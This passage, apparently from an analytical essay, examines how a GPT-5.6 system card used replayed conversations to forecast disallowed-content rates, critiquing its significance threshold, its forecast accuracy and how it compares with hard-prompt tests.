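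OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a clearer example of a forecast in use. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and compared the results with a replay by GPT-5.5 itself, so that flaws in the environment would affect both. The card forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with two significant changes: disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad answers on mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. These rates are for the model alone, before other safeguards block anything.

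OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk profile, because the rate remained low. The forecast itself is doubtful, because in the earlier study the replay predicted the wrong direction for sexual content in all three releases. OpenAI also counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, that threshold would produce one false alarm on average.

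On the hard-prompt tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on sexual content but worse on gore, where its share of acceptable answers fell from 80% to 71%. The replay found no significant changes besides the two above. Both results could be correct, because a model can get worse at handling difficult gore requests that hardly anyone makes. A developer that ran only one of the tests would have missed the problem found by the other.

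OpenAI had improved the replay by then. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2. This isn't comparable with the earlier 1.5, which also includes the effect of users' conversations changing between models. Checking the new forecasts against production traffic would give a better measure of their accuracy, but OpenAI hadn't been able to do that for GPT-5.5. It had changed the replay so much since April that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. It said it would prioritize such checks in future system cards.

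OpenAI says it has already used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform decisions about safeguards and releases, but it doesn't name any of those decisions in the announcement. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol after seeing an unfavourable forecast. That was probably reasonable for an increase of 20 answers in 100,000. Such decisions would be easier to judge if OpenAI stated, before running the replay, what forecast rate would make it delay a release.
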